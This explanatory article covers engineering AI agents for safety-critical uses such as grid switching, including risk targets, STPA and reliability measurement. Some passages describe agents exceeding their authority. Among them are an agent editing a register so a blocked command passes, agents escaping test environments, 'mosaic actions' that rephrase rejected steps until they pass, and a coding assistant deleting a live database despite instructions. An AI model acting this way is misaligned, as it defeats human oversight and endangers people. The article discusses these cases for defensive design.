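# Systems engineering for superintelligent agents in safety-critical settings

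## What safety-critical use demands of a powerful agent

Systems engineering is the discipline of making parts, people and procedures work together to do a stated job over a system's working life. It is strictest for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or severely damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, hospital ventilators, railway signalling and power grid controls. Companies and researchers now propose giving some of the work in these settings to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by acting through tools, software or machines. A superintelligent agent is one that outperforms the best human experts at the work it is given, including the experts who would check it. Its advantage over those experts causes much of the difficulty, because safety engineering has always relied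 on somebody competent to check the work.

No safety-critical system is perfectly safe. A committee of the US National Academies defined risk in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) as a combination of the frequency and severity of harm. It counted a system as safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting. Passengers on a commercial flight expect less risk than a military crew in the same aircraft, and the Wright brothers accepted far more than either. The committee also noted that too strict a limit holds back useful inventions.

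Established fields tolerate very little risk. The committee put the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Airlines can support that figure because they have enormous field exposure, meaning the hours, miles or commands of real operation over which people count failures, while a new agent has almost none.

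### From requirements to operation

NASA's *SEH 2.0 Fundamentals of Systems Engineering* defines a system as the combination of elements that together produce the capability required to meet a need. These elements include personnel, processes and procedures. According to NASA, what the whole adds beyond the separate contributions of its parts comes mainly from how they are connected. An agent in a grid control room would be one element among relays, sensors, rulebooks and human dispatchers.

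Systems engineering is usually drawn as a V. Down the left side, engineers start with a concept of operations, a set of scenarios describing how people will use the system and what happens when parts of it break. They derive requirements from it ("the system shall..."), divide those among subsystems, and continue until each piece is small enough to build or buy. Up the right side, they integrate the pieces and test each level against its requirements. The finished system then goes to its users, who operate and maintain it until they retire it.

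The right side of the V-model includes both verification and validation. Verification shows that a system meets its specification. Validation shows that the specification fits the real need, which is why NASA ties it to the concept of operations and to realistic conditions of use. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail validation.

Alongside this work, engineers list the system's hazards, which are states that can lead to harm if outside conditions are unfavourable. For each hazard, they devise a safeguard and estimate the remaining risk. They also specify an operating envelope, the conditions under which the system may act and for which the evidence about it holds. They present the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

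The order matters because early choices are hard to undo. NASA reproduces a Defense Acquisition University illustration in which a project has spent about 15 percent of its lifetime cost by the end of design but has committed about 75 percent. General-purpose agents fit this order badly because a developer trains the agent on very broad data before an operator, such as one running a substation, writes requirements for it. The National Academies committee made a related complaint that much of what engineers know about validating software assumes a specification drove its development, which is not true of machine-learned models.

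### A system that worked as specified

Safety engineers distinguish between capability, reliability and safety, which people often confuse. Capability is what an agent or any other machine can do at its best or on average. Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job over a stated period under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it is a property of the whole system, never of one component. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a system can be strong in one of these properties and weak in another.

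The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, described the original logic in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS acted whenever the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, it acted again five seconds later.

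On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

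MCAS did what its specification required, repeatedly and on time. In their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, concluded that the reliance on one sensor "met all certification requirements" and also that MCAS "was not a fail-safe design". Both statements are true because of the assumptions behind the requirements. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second-lowest of four severity grades, so it did not have to analyse how each part could fail and what would follow. The KNKT thought such an analysis would have exposed the dependence on one sensor. The rating depended on pilots responding correctly within about three seconds. Boeing's simulator tests of the hazard moved the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, although the final design allowed 2.5, and they did not reproduce a faulty sensor.

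The faulty sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off a false stall warning and corrupted the airspeed and altitude shown to the captain. This was a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because of one shared cause, and the many alarms obscured the real problem. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight met the same fault. They needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it, then switched off the electric trim and completed the flight by hand.

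The design of MCAS was not the only problem. An alert meant to tell pilots that the two sensors disagreed did not work on aircraft without an optional display, which Boeing had not intended, and KNKT listed failures of repair, record-keeping and crew coordination among nine contributing factors. Investigators also disagree about the second crash. The Ethiopian final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, named repeated MCAS inputs caused by an erroneous sensor reading as the probable cause. According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB accepted the role of MCAS but maintained that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. Even if the NTSB is right, the design was safe only if pilots quickly diagnosed a confusing fault, and on three flights they did not behave as Boeing had assumed.

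The repair put limits and checks around MCAS. The US regulator, the FAA (2020), required MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event, and stop at a point that leaves the pilots enough control to fly the aircraft. Boeing also added a monitor that detects and shuts down erroneous stabilizer commands. Engineers would call this monitor a guard, which is a separate component that checks each proposed action while the system runs and can block it. A guard usually has a fallback, a simpler controller or safe state that the system switches to when the main controller cannot be relied on. In this case, the fallback is for pilots to fly without MCAS. The FAA's review took more than 22 months and 60,000 staff hours. MCAS was a narrow function whose logic can be described in a paragraph, but reviewers would have no such short description of an agent that writes its own plans.

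### What agents can do in December 2026

Agents are now very good at work that is done on a computer and has easily checked results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, followed within a day. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The same month, *Fortune* described how OpenAI's consumer agents, called Dots, browse, send email and make purchases through their users' accounts.

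AI is already superintelligent at some narrow work, including parts of mathematics, but not yet at the general operation of physical systems. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents for power systems, vehicles and robots, computing centres and communication networks. In all four fields, it finds a gap between researchers' benchmarks and operators' requirements, and a lack of safety guarantees for conditions unlike those the agent was built on.

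### Why more capability need not bring the evidence

A better agent probably makes fewer mistakes and may well be safer, but improvement alone may not close this gap, because it is still hard to show that the agent is safer.

Suppose a hypothetical "switching agent" issues 10,000 remote switching commands a year on a regional electricity network, and tests show that 99.9 percent of its commands are correct. That leaves about ten wrong commands a year, but the score doesn't indicate what they are. One agent with this score might wrongly decline ten harmless requests. Another might, once a year, put voltage on a line that a repair crew is touching. An average weighs these errors equally, and the dangerous kind may be too rare to appear in the tests.

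Models are also further from the required reliability than a good benchmark score suggests. The National Academies committee contrasted a 5 percent error rate, excellent on a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers demand of some critical subsystems, and judged the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose, since errors per image and subsystem failure rates measure different things, and models have improved considerably since that benchmark was hard. But an error rate of one in a thousand would still be a million times too high. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google found that the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of easy questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to stay right across repeats and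 close variants.

A system can be unsafe even if one of its components is highly skilled. If a stuck indicator shows a closed breaker as open, the switching agent can reason correctly from that reading and still issue a command that injures someone, much as MCAS moved the stabilizer correctly for a false angle reading. Al-Refai and colleagues therefore argue that trustworthiness cannot be a property of the AI model alone. They add that agents pose a particular difficulty because they observe, reason and act in a loop, so small errors can accumulate from one step to the next, and some actions are irreversible. A capable agent might notice that the breaker reading conflicts with the current on the line, whereas MCAS had no means of detecting such a conflict. But before relying on that ability, people would need evidence that the agent notices in nearly every case, including cases its testers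 had not thought of, which is again the problem of rare failures.

The remaining difficulty is that a superintelligent agent is more skilled than the person who checks its plans. A dispatcher's review of a junior colleague's plan is valuable because of the dispatcher's greater skill. A reviewer who cannot follow the agent's plan may reject it and lose the benefit of the agent, or approve it because of the agent's record, which adds no new evidence. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof that no reader would have found. Software can also answer some questions about a grid, such as whether a command would overload a line. But no comparable checker exists for whether a switching sequence is wise during a storm, with crews in the field and a hospital on backup power.

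Agents may become skilled enough to run a power grid, an aircraft or a hospital ward well before anyone can show that they are safe enough to do so. Safety engineering requirements, more than capability, would then determine when they are deployed. People who work on AI and on safety disagree about whether this is likely. Much depends on how far capable agents can help produce the missing evidence, by finding hazards, writing tests and proving properties of their own designs, and how much of it can come only from years of operation and from evaluators independent of the agent.

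## Setting out the agent's job, its hazards and the failure rate allowed

Every later test, proof and approval of an agent is based on a written statement of its job. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. When the model, its tools or its surroundings change, engineers must retest whatever the change affects.

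### What the agent may do, where, and on whose authority

For a component with one function, such as MCAS, the statement is short. For the switching agent, the invented example from the previous section, it might read as follows. The agent may open and close remotely controlled switches at 40 named substations. It may act only while its readings of voltage and switch position are less than ten seconds old, no more than two main lines are out of service, and it can reach the permit register, where dispatchers record which crews are working on which lines. It may not edit that register, change the settings of protective relays or override a lock. A dispatcher must confirm any command that restores voltage to a line after repair work. If any condition fails, the agent stops and hands over.

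Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account (a program's login that nobody assumes is safe). A login without write access prevents the agent from editing the register, while an instruction not to edit it only makes an edit less likely.

The statement is much harder to write for a general agent, because nobody designed the agent to do a fixed list of things. It can write code, search files, send messages and combine whatever tools it has. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covers only single-task agents, because the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes precise safety requirements hard to state. An operator can reduce the problem by giving a general agent few tools. The switching agent may be able to write an email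 that persuades a technician to close a switch by hand, but if it has no way to send messages, the engineers can leave that route out of their analysis.

Published incidents suggest that operators often leave such routes open. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 reports of agents exceeding their approved limits and found that the environment allowed the out-of-scope effect in 20 of them. This figure probably overstates how often routes are left open, since attempts that the environment blocks are less likely to be published. It still supports enforcing the envelope outside the agent.

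Someone or something must also detect when conditions leave the envelope. The National Academies committee wanted a detector that prevents the system from operating outside its approved domain, and warned that a detector built on machine learning will make errors too. It added that in open environments a system encounters new situations even inside its domain. On a power grid, simple software can check the age of a reading or count the lines out of service. It is harder to establish whether a crew has left a line, and the agent's main hazard depends on this.

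### From losses to causes with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of finding hazards that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the weapons software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position, even though no component had failed. An agent that chooses its own means can make many more substitutions than that software.

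The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes that the people affected want to prevent. For the switching agent, these include death or injury, damaged equipment and a long loss of supply. Engineers then name the hazards that lead to those losses. Under the handbook's criteria, as restated in *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment and that the system never needs to be in to do its job. A stuck breaker indicator is not a hazard because it is a cause inside one component, a storm is not because it is part of the environment, and a live line is not because lines are live in normal service. The agent's main hazard is therefore that a line is live while people are working on it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that engineers can invert a hazard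 to get a safety constraint. Here, the constraint is that no line may be live while people are working on it.

Next, the engineers draw the control structure, a diagram that shows each controller, what it commands and what information it gets back. Controllers can be people, teams, programs or AI agents, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). In the example, a dispatcher instructs the agent, and the agent commands the switches that connect or disconnect each line. The agent receives voltage, current and switch positions in return. It learns where the crew is only from the permit register, which a dispatcher updates after a phone call. The diagram shows that none of the agent's sensors measures the crew's location, on which the agent's main hazard depends.

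The engineers then go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA supplies four prompts, and for the switching agent they might produce these answers:

| Prompt | Unsafe action by the switching agent |
|---|---|
| Command not given | The agent does not disconnect a line after a crew reports that it is still live |
| Command given | The agent reconnects a line while a crew holds a permit to work on it |
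| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent reconnects a line after one of two crews has left, but before the other has |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent stops after disconnecting one end of a line that can draw power from both ends |

The last step is to work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, there are several ways the agent could reconnect a line while a crew holds a permit. The register may be wrong because a dispatcher closed the permit before the crew phoned to extend its work. The agent may confuse two lines with similar names, or rely on an old note in its memory. It may choose the right switch, but an outdated address table may send the command to a different one. It may also close a switch elsewhere in the network, so that power reaches the crew backwards through a transformer. Each scenario leads to a requirement.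 Because power can reach the crew backwards, for instance, a check on the agent must trace power through the whole network, not just look at the switch being operated.

These lists grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 causal scenarios. A team can work through that many if the agent only operates a set of switches. If it also writes code and sends messages, its possible commands can't all be listed, which is another reason to analyse the agent at the point where its decisions reach equipment.

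### What STPA has found in AI agents

Published applications of STPA to agents are recent and mostly small. Doshi and colleagues analysed a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. They described how the agent could move a work meeting that clashed with a user's medical appointment, then reveal the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though each tool worked properly. From this they derived two rules: no email may contain details that must be kept private from its recipient, and every change to an event must lead directly to an email to each attendee.

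In their design, a program outside the agent intercepts each tool call and blocks it, allows it, requires a follow-up or asks the user. They modelled this in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches all sequences of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none once they were added, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. The team checked only a model of the tools and had yet to build the enforcement program for real agents. They also conceded that safety-critical settings may call for very limited autonomy, or for no agent at all.

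Senczyszyn and colleagues used an adapted STPA to set an operating envelope for a simulated delivery drone whose controller had learned by trial and error. Engineers cannot read individual control decisions out of such a controller, so the team divided the mission into phases, tested one phase under increasing disturbance, and searched the flight paths for the four types of unsafe action. The drone got past a tree in every trial in still air and in a light breeze, in 95 percent of trials at a wind speed of 4.5 metres per second, and in 55 percent at 9 metres per second. The team traced most failures to evasive manoeuvres of the wrong strength, and concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second.

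That conclusion is too generous for safety-critical use. A 95 percent success rate means one failure in 20, and the team ran only 20 flights in each of the conditions it described in detail. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which was the first hazard on the team's list. The study shows how to draw an envelope from test results, but engineers first have to decide what failure rate they will accept.

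Other groups have used STPA on larger AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that the method can uncover causes that less structured analysis may miss. None of this work yet shows that agents analysed with STPA have fewer accidents in service.

### Failures at four levels

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, works in the opposite direction. Engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects upwards. Leveson and Thomas object that this assumes parts behave the same way alone as they do together, which is often untrue of software. They report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they are STPA's leading advocates, and their handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for these comparisons, so the claim needs independent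 support.

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA in a way that meets part of this objection, because their version includes failures in which no part breaks. They sort failures into four levels:

- **Technical component.** The model or its data pipeline produces something wrong. The switching agent misreads a network diagram.
- **Operational loop.** Each output looks plausible, but the cycle of observing, planning and acting goes wrong. The agent trusts an outdated note, skips a check or asks for help too late.
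- **Agentic conduct.** The agent goes beyond its authority. It finds a way to edit the permit register so that a blocked command will pass.
- **Network and governance.** The arrangement of agents and people fails. Two agents built on the same model approve each other's plans and share the same mistake.

One incident can involve all four. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which an agent found a way out of its test environment, continued past the intended boundary, affected real systems and revealed weak oversight by the people running the test.

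For each type of failure, their analysis lists causes, warning signs and controls. Unsafe actions, for example, can come from ambiguous instructions, excess permissions or a mistaken target. One warning sign is an attempt to act on something outside the task, and the controls include minimal permissions and an independent check before each action. The failure table complements STPA well, because STPA identifies the commands that must not reach the switches and the people who run the agent can use the table to see what to watch for day to day.

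Pan and colleagues define failure more strictly than most. They count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and a handover to a person as a success if the agent recognised a gap in its reasoning. If the switching agent confuses two lines and reconnects one that happens to be safe, nobody is hurt, but the next such confusion could kill someone. These failures are hard to detect because, as they acknowledge, an agent's written reasoning may be a justification produced afterwards. They also decline to estimate failure rates from incident reports, because the reports rarely record how many hours or actions went by without an incident.

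### How rare is rare enough

The permitted failure rate starts from a judgement about acceptable risk, which engineers then convert into a figure they can test. Suppose that the network's operator and its regulator will accept at most one dangerous command carried out in 1,000 years. Omron, in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, gives the usual conversion for a protective device: divide the tolerable rate of the hazard by the rate at which people call on the device. The same division works for commands. The switching agent issues 10,000 a year, so:

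(1 dangerous command ÷ 1,000 years) ÷ (10,000 commands ÷ 1 year) = 1 in 10 million, or 10⁻⁷ per command.

An agent that made one such error a year would miss the target by a factor of 1,000, even if the rest of its work were perfect. The target counts only commands that are carried out, so a guard that blocks some dangerous commands can help meet it. The overall risk also depends on how many networks use the agent. If 100 similar networks adopted the same agent and each just met the target, a dangerous command would be carried out somewhere every ten years on average.

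The main international standard is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). It grades safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers measure dangerous failures per demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year (low-demand mode), and per hour for those that act more often or continuously. The low-demand bands below come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), and the hourly bands come from the standard.

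| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | ≥10⁻⁵ to <10⁻⁴ | ≥10⁻⁹ to <10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | ≥10⁻⁴ to <10⁻³ | ≥10⁻⁸ to <10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | ≥10⁻³ to <10⁻² | ≥10⁻⁷ to <10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | ≥10⁻² to <10⁻¹ | ≥10⁻⁶ to <10⁻⁵ |

An agent that issues 10,000 commands a year acts more than once an hour, so the hourly column applies. At that rate, a target of 10⁻⁷ per command allows one dangerous command in 1,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (a year has 8,760 hours). That is in SIL 2, close to the border with SIL 3. Using the low-demand column is an easy mistake, and it makes the target look 100 times stricter than the best figure there. The invented target is demanding but ordinary, and industry already holds some shutdown systems to stricter ones.

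The standard also sets the lowest failure figures anyone may claim for a single safety system, 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, which it describes as what relatively complex systems could achieve at the time. It distinguishes random failures, such as a worn relay, from systematic faults, such as a mistake in the software or its specification, and says the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. A developer may instead claim the target by meeting all the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling such faults. A software integrity level therefore mostly describes how people built the software. Most of an agent's dangerous errors would probably be systematic, and its developers did not build it by writing and reviewing code line by line, so much of the standard's usual support for the claimed figure is missing.

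A calculated rate can also be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas recount that the manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

US and European aviation regulators expect any failure condition that would be catastrophic for a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The reasoning behind this figure is fairly rough. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gives one per 10 million flight hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided by 100. The switching agent's target must likewise be divided among its hazards. If ten lethal hazards were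 each allowed to occur once in 1,000 years, the total would be one every 100 years.

British safety law also requires employers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", even after they meet a numerical target. They must adopt a further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. British practice treats a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death as about the most a worker should bear, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Suppose 200 line workers share the risk from the switching agent, and it issues an average of one dangerous command every 1,000 years, each killing two of them. Each worker's yearly risk of death is then 1 in 100,000. This is tolerable but above the broadly acceptable level, so the operator must keep looking for reasonably practicable improvements. One candidate is a mechanical lock that a crew puts on a switch before starting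 work, which fits the advice of HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, to favour simple technical measures over complex ones.

### Hazards that nobody listed

All of these targets apply only to hazards that somebody has written down. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA can find "unknown unknowns" early in development, but Senczyszyn and colleagues say that their own version cannot guarantee to find every loss scenario. An agent that is more inventive than the analysts makes an incomplete list more dangerous, even if it has no hostile intent. If a dispatcher tells the switching agent to restore a hospital's supply quickly, it may find a sequence of steps that no engineer has considered, much as the weapons software found a better-placed missile.

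Checking each step separately may not help. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes "mosaic actions", in which a forbidden result breaks down into steps that each look harmless. On the example grid, there may be three switches that are each safe to close while the other two are open, but closing all three puts voltage on a crew's line. The paper also warns that an agent may correctly reject a forbidden action, then rephrase it several times until it passes. Engineers can examine every combination of situation and response for a simple deterministic controller, but not for an agent whose plans depend on everything it has recently read.

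There are several ways to lengthen the list. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for causal scenarios so that reviewers can look for gaps. The National Academies committee suggested that several teams write requirements independently and compare them, treating good agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found language models effective at working through a checklist of unsafe actions. But AI tools can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and found, among other problems, that someone could steer the results by tampering with the system description, and that the tool could email a report with errors still unresolved.

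A superintelligent agent might be the best available hazard analyst, since it could find sequences of events that its designers missed. It would also be the hardest to check, because its human reviewers might not notice what it left out. If the analyst and the switching agent share a model, they may miss the same hazards. Engineers can reasonably use the agent to add hazards to the list, but its failure to find more is poor evidence that the list is complete.

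A stronger answer is to constrain outcomes, so that nobody needs to foresee every path. The rule "no voltage on a line with an open permit" covers the backward path through the transformer, the three harmless-looking switches, and any cleverer sequence with the same result. Before each command, a separate program works out which lines would be live afterwards and blocks the command if any of them has an open permit. It can do this without understanding the agent's plan. The calendar rules of Doshi and colleagues also constrain outcomes, blocking private details from an email whatever led the agent to include them.

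This answer is convincing for the switching agent's main hazard because electricity reaches a line through physical connections, the network has a finite number of switches, and software can trace the result of closing any of them. It still relies on a correct model of the network and an accurate register of where the crews are. It fails if the agent can bypass the check, for example by persuading a dispatcher to close a permit early, so the agent's tools and permissions matter as much as the rule. Blocking a command is also not always safe, because a hospital may be waiting for the power.

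The approach is weaker where nobody can compute the outcome in advance. An agent that adjusts treatment on a hospital ward should not make a patient worse, but no program can reliably predict whether a given dose will do so. Engineers have to use narrower limits instead, such as a maximum dose, and so must again foresee the paths to harm. An outcome constraint also protects only against outcomes that someone has named. If nobody had listed a blackout in a neighbouring network as a hazard, the switching agent could push that network towards one to keep its own lines safe and still meet its 10⁻⁷ target.

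## Measuring how reliable an agent is

The hypothetical switching agent is allowed to carry out at most one dangerous command in ten million. Ordinary AI benchmarks cannot detect failures that rare. Most give a model one attempt at each task and report the percentage it gets right. An operator also needs to know whether the agent will behave the same way when it repeats a task, whether rewording an instruction changes its behaviour, whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and how much damage its errors do. Several groups now try to measure these properties, and the simplest method is to give an agent the same task more than once.

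### One success in five tries, or five

Researchers score repeated attempts in two ways. The first, pass@k, counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. The second, pass^k, counts it only if the agent succeeds every time. For an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of attempts, each independent of the others, the results for five attempts are very different:

At least one success: 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999 percent

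Five successes: 0.9⁵ = 59 percent

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits work where failures can be discarded, such as a mathematician keeping the one good proof out of five. A grid operator cannot take back a command that put voltage on a line where people are working, so pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is the more suitable measure there.

The calculation changes if the failures cluster on particular tasks. An agent that always succeeds on nine tenths of its tasks and always fails on the rest scores 90 percent on both measures, and engineers can identify the tasks it fails and keep them outside the operating envelope. Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and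 three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Twelve measures from Princeton

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure reliability. The Princeton team was responding to cases such as a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They reviewed the equipment requirements in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control, and found four in common: equipment should behave the same way each time (consistency), cope with disturbances (robustness), fail in ways people can anticipate (predictability) and do limited harm when it fails (safety). They turned these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

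| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action types | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| Consistency | Action order | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and tool use are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
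| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool names change, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy on paraphrased instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often the agent gives a success higher confidence than a failure |
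| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the consequences are when it does break one |

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. The team left safety out because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would still get a good average.

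They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

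Each agent attempted every task five times, with the deliberate randomness in its output switched off where the developer allowed it. The team then reworded each instruction five ways, gave tools a 20 percent chance of failing, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A separate language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

The outcome consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. Four successes in five runs give p = 0.8, so the score for that task is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two agents with 80 percent accuracy can therefore have different scores. An agent that succeeds in 80 percent of its runs on every task scores 0.36,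 while one that always succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1.

Four readers reported a mistake in the preprint's formula for this measure. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* says the original formula overstated the spread of results by a factor of k/(k − 1), or 1.25 for five runs. Any task with both successes and failures scored below zero, which the software rounded up to zero, so four successes in five scored no better than three. The corrected formula describes the observed runs properly, but its scores are slightly too high when there are only five runs. An agent with a true success rate of 80 percent on a task will sometimes succeed in all five runs by luck, and its expected score is about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

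### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In the tracker's current figures, the least accurate of the 15 agents completes 16.7 percent of tasks and scores 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate completes 80.0 percent and scores 0.85.

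The separate measures matter more to an operator than the total. Most agents handled failing tools and altered data formats almost perfectly, yet many did worse when somebody reworded the instruction. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. This may be harmless in customer service, but on a power network, working on a line before disconnecting it can be fatal. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the larger models having more ways to solve a problem.

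Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination did not improve reliably. An agent that gets 80 percent of its tasks right and reports 80 percent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish the tasks it got right from the ones it got wrong. The most accurate agent in Princeton's tracker is close to this, with a discrimination score of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. That signal is too weak for an operator to rely on if they want the switching agent to hand over whenever it is unsure.

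Separate measures of reliability would be unnecessary for an agent that never failed, because it would be perfectly consistent and its confidence would not matter. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but they answer that current models are far from perfect accuracy, that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks, and that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. Their last point is the most convincing. The argument about harder benchmarks is weaker for a fixed job, since running a grid does not become harder because models improve. Their formula also gives some support to the view that these measures matter less as accuracy rises. At 80 percent accuracy, outcome consistency can lie anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but at 99 percent it cannot fall below 0.96. Very accurate agents therefore differ little in outcome consistency, and an operator learns more from examining the consequences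 of their remaining errors.

Reliability can also improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve fast. Between the least and the most accurate agents in the tracker, the share of failed tasks drops from 83 to 20 percent, about fourfold. The share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule drops from 33 percent to 1 percent, more than thirtyfold. The shortfall in the overall reliability score, which excludes rule-breaking, only halves, from 0.31 to 0.15. So the claim that reliability lags accuracy depends partly on which measures the overall score includes. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately trained models for calibration and safety. They think consistency and discrimination are either harder to improve or have not yet been a focus of training. If the second explanation is right, the lag could shrink quickly.

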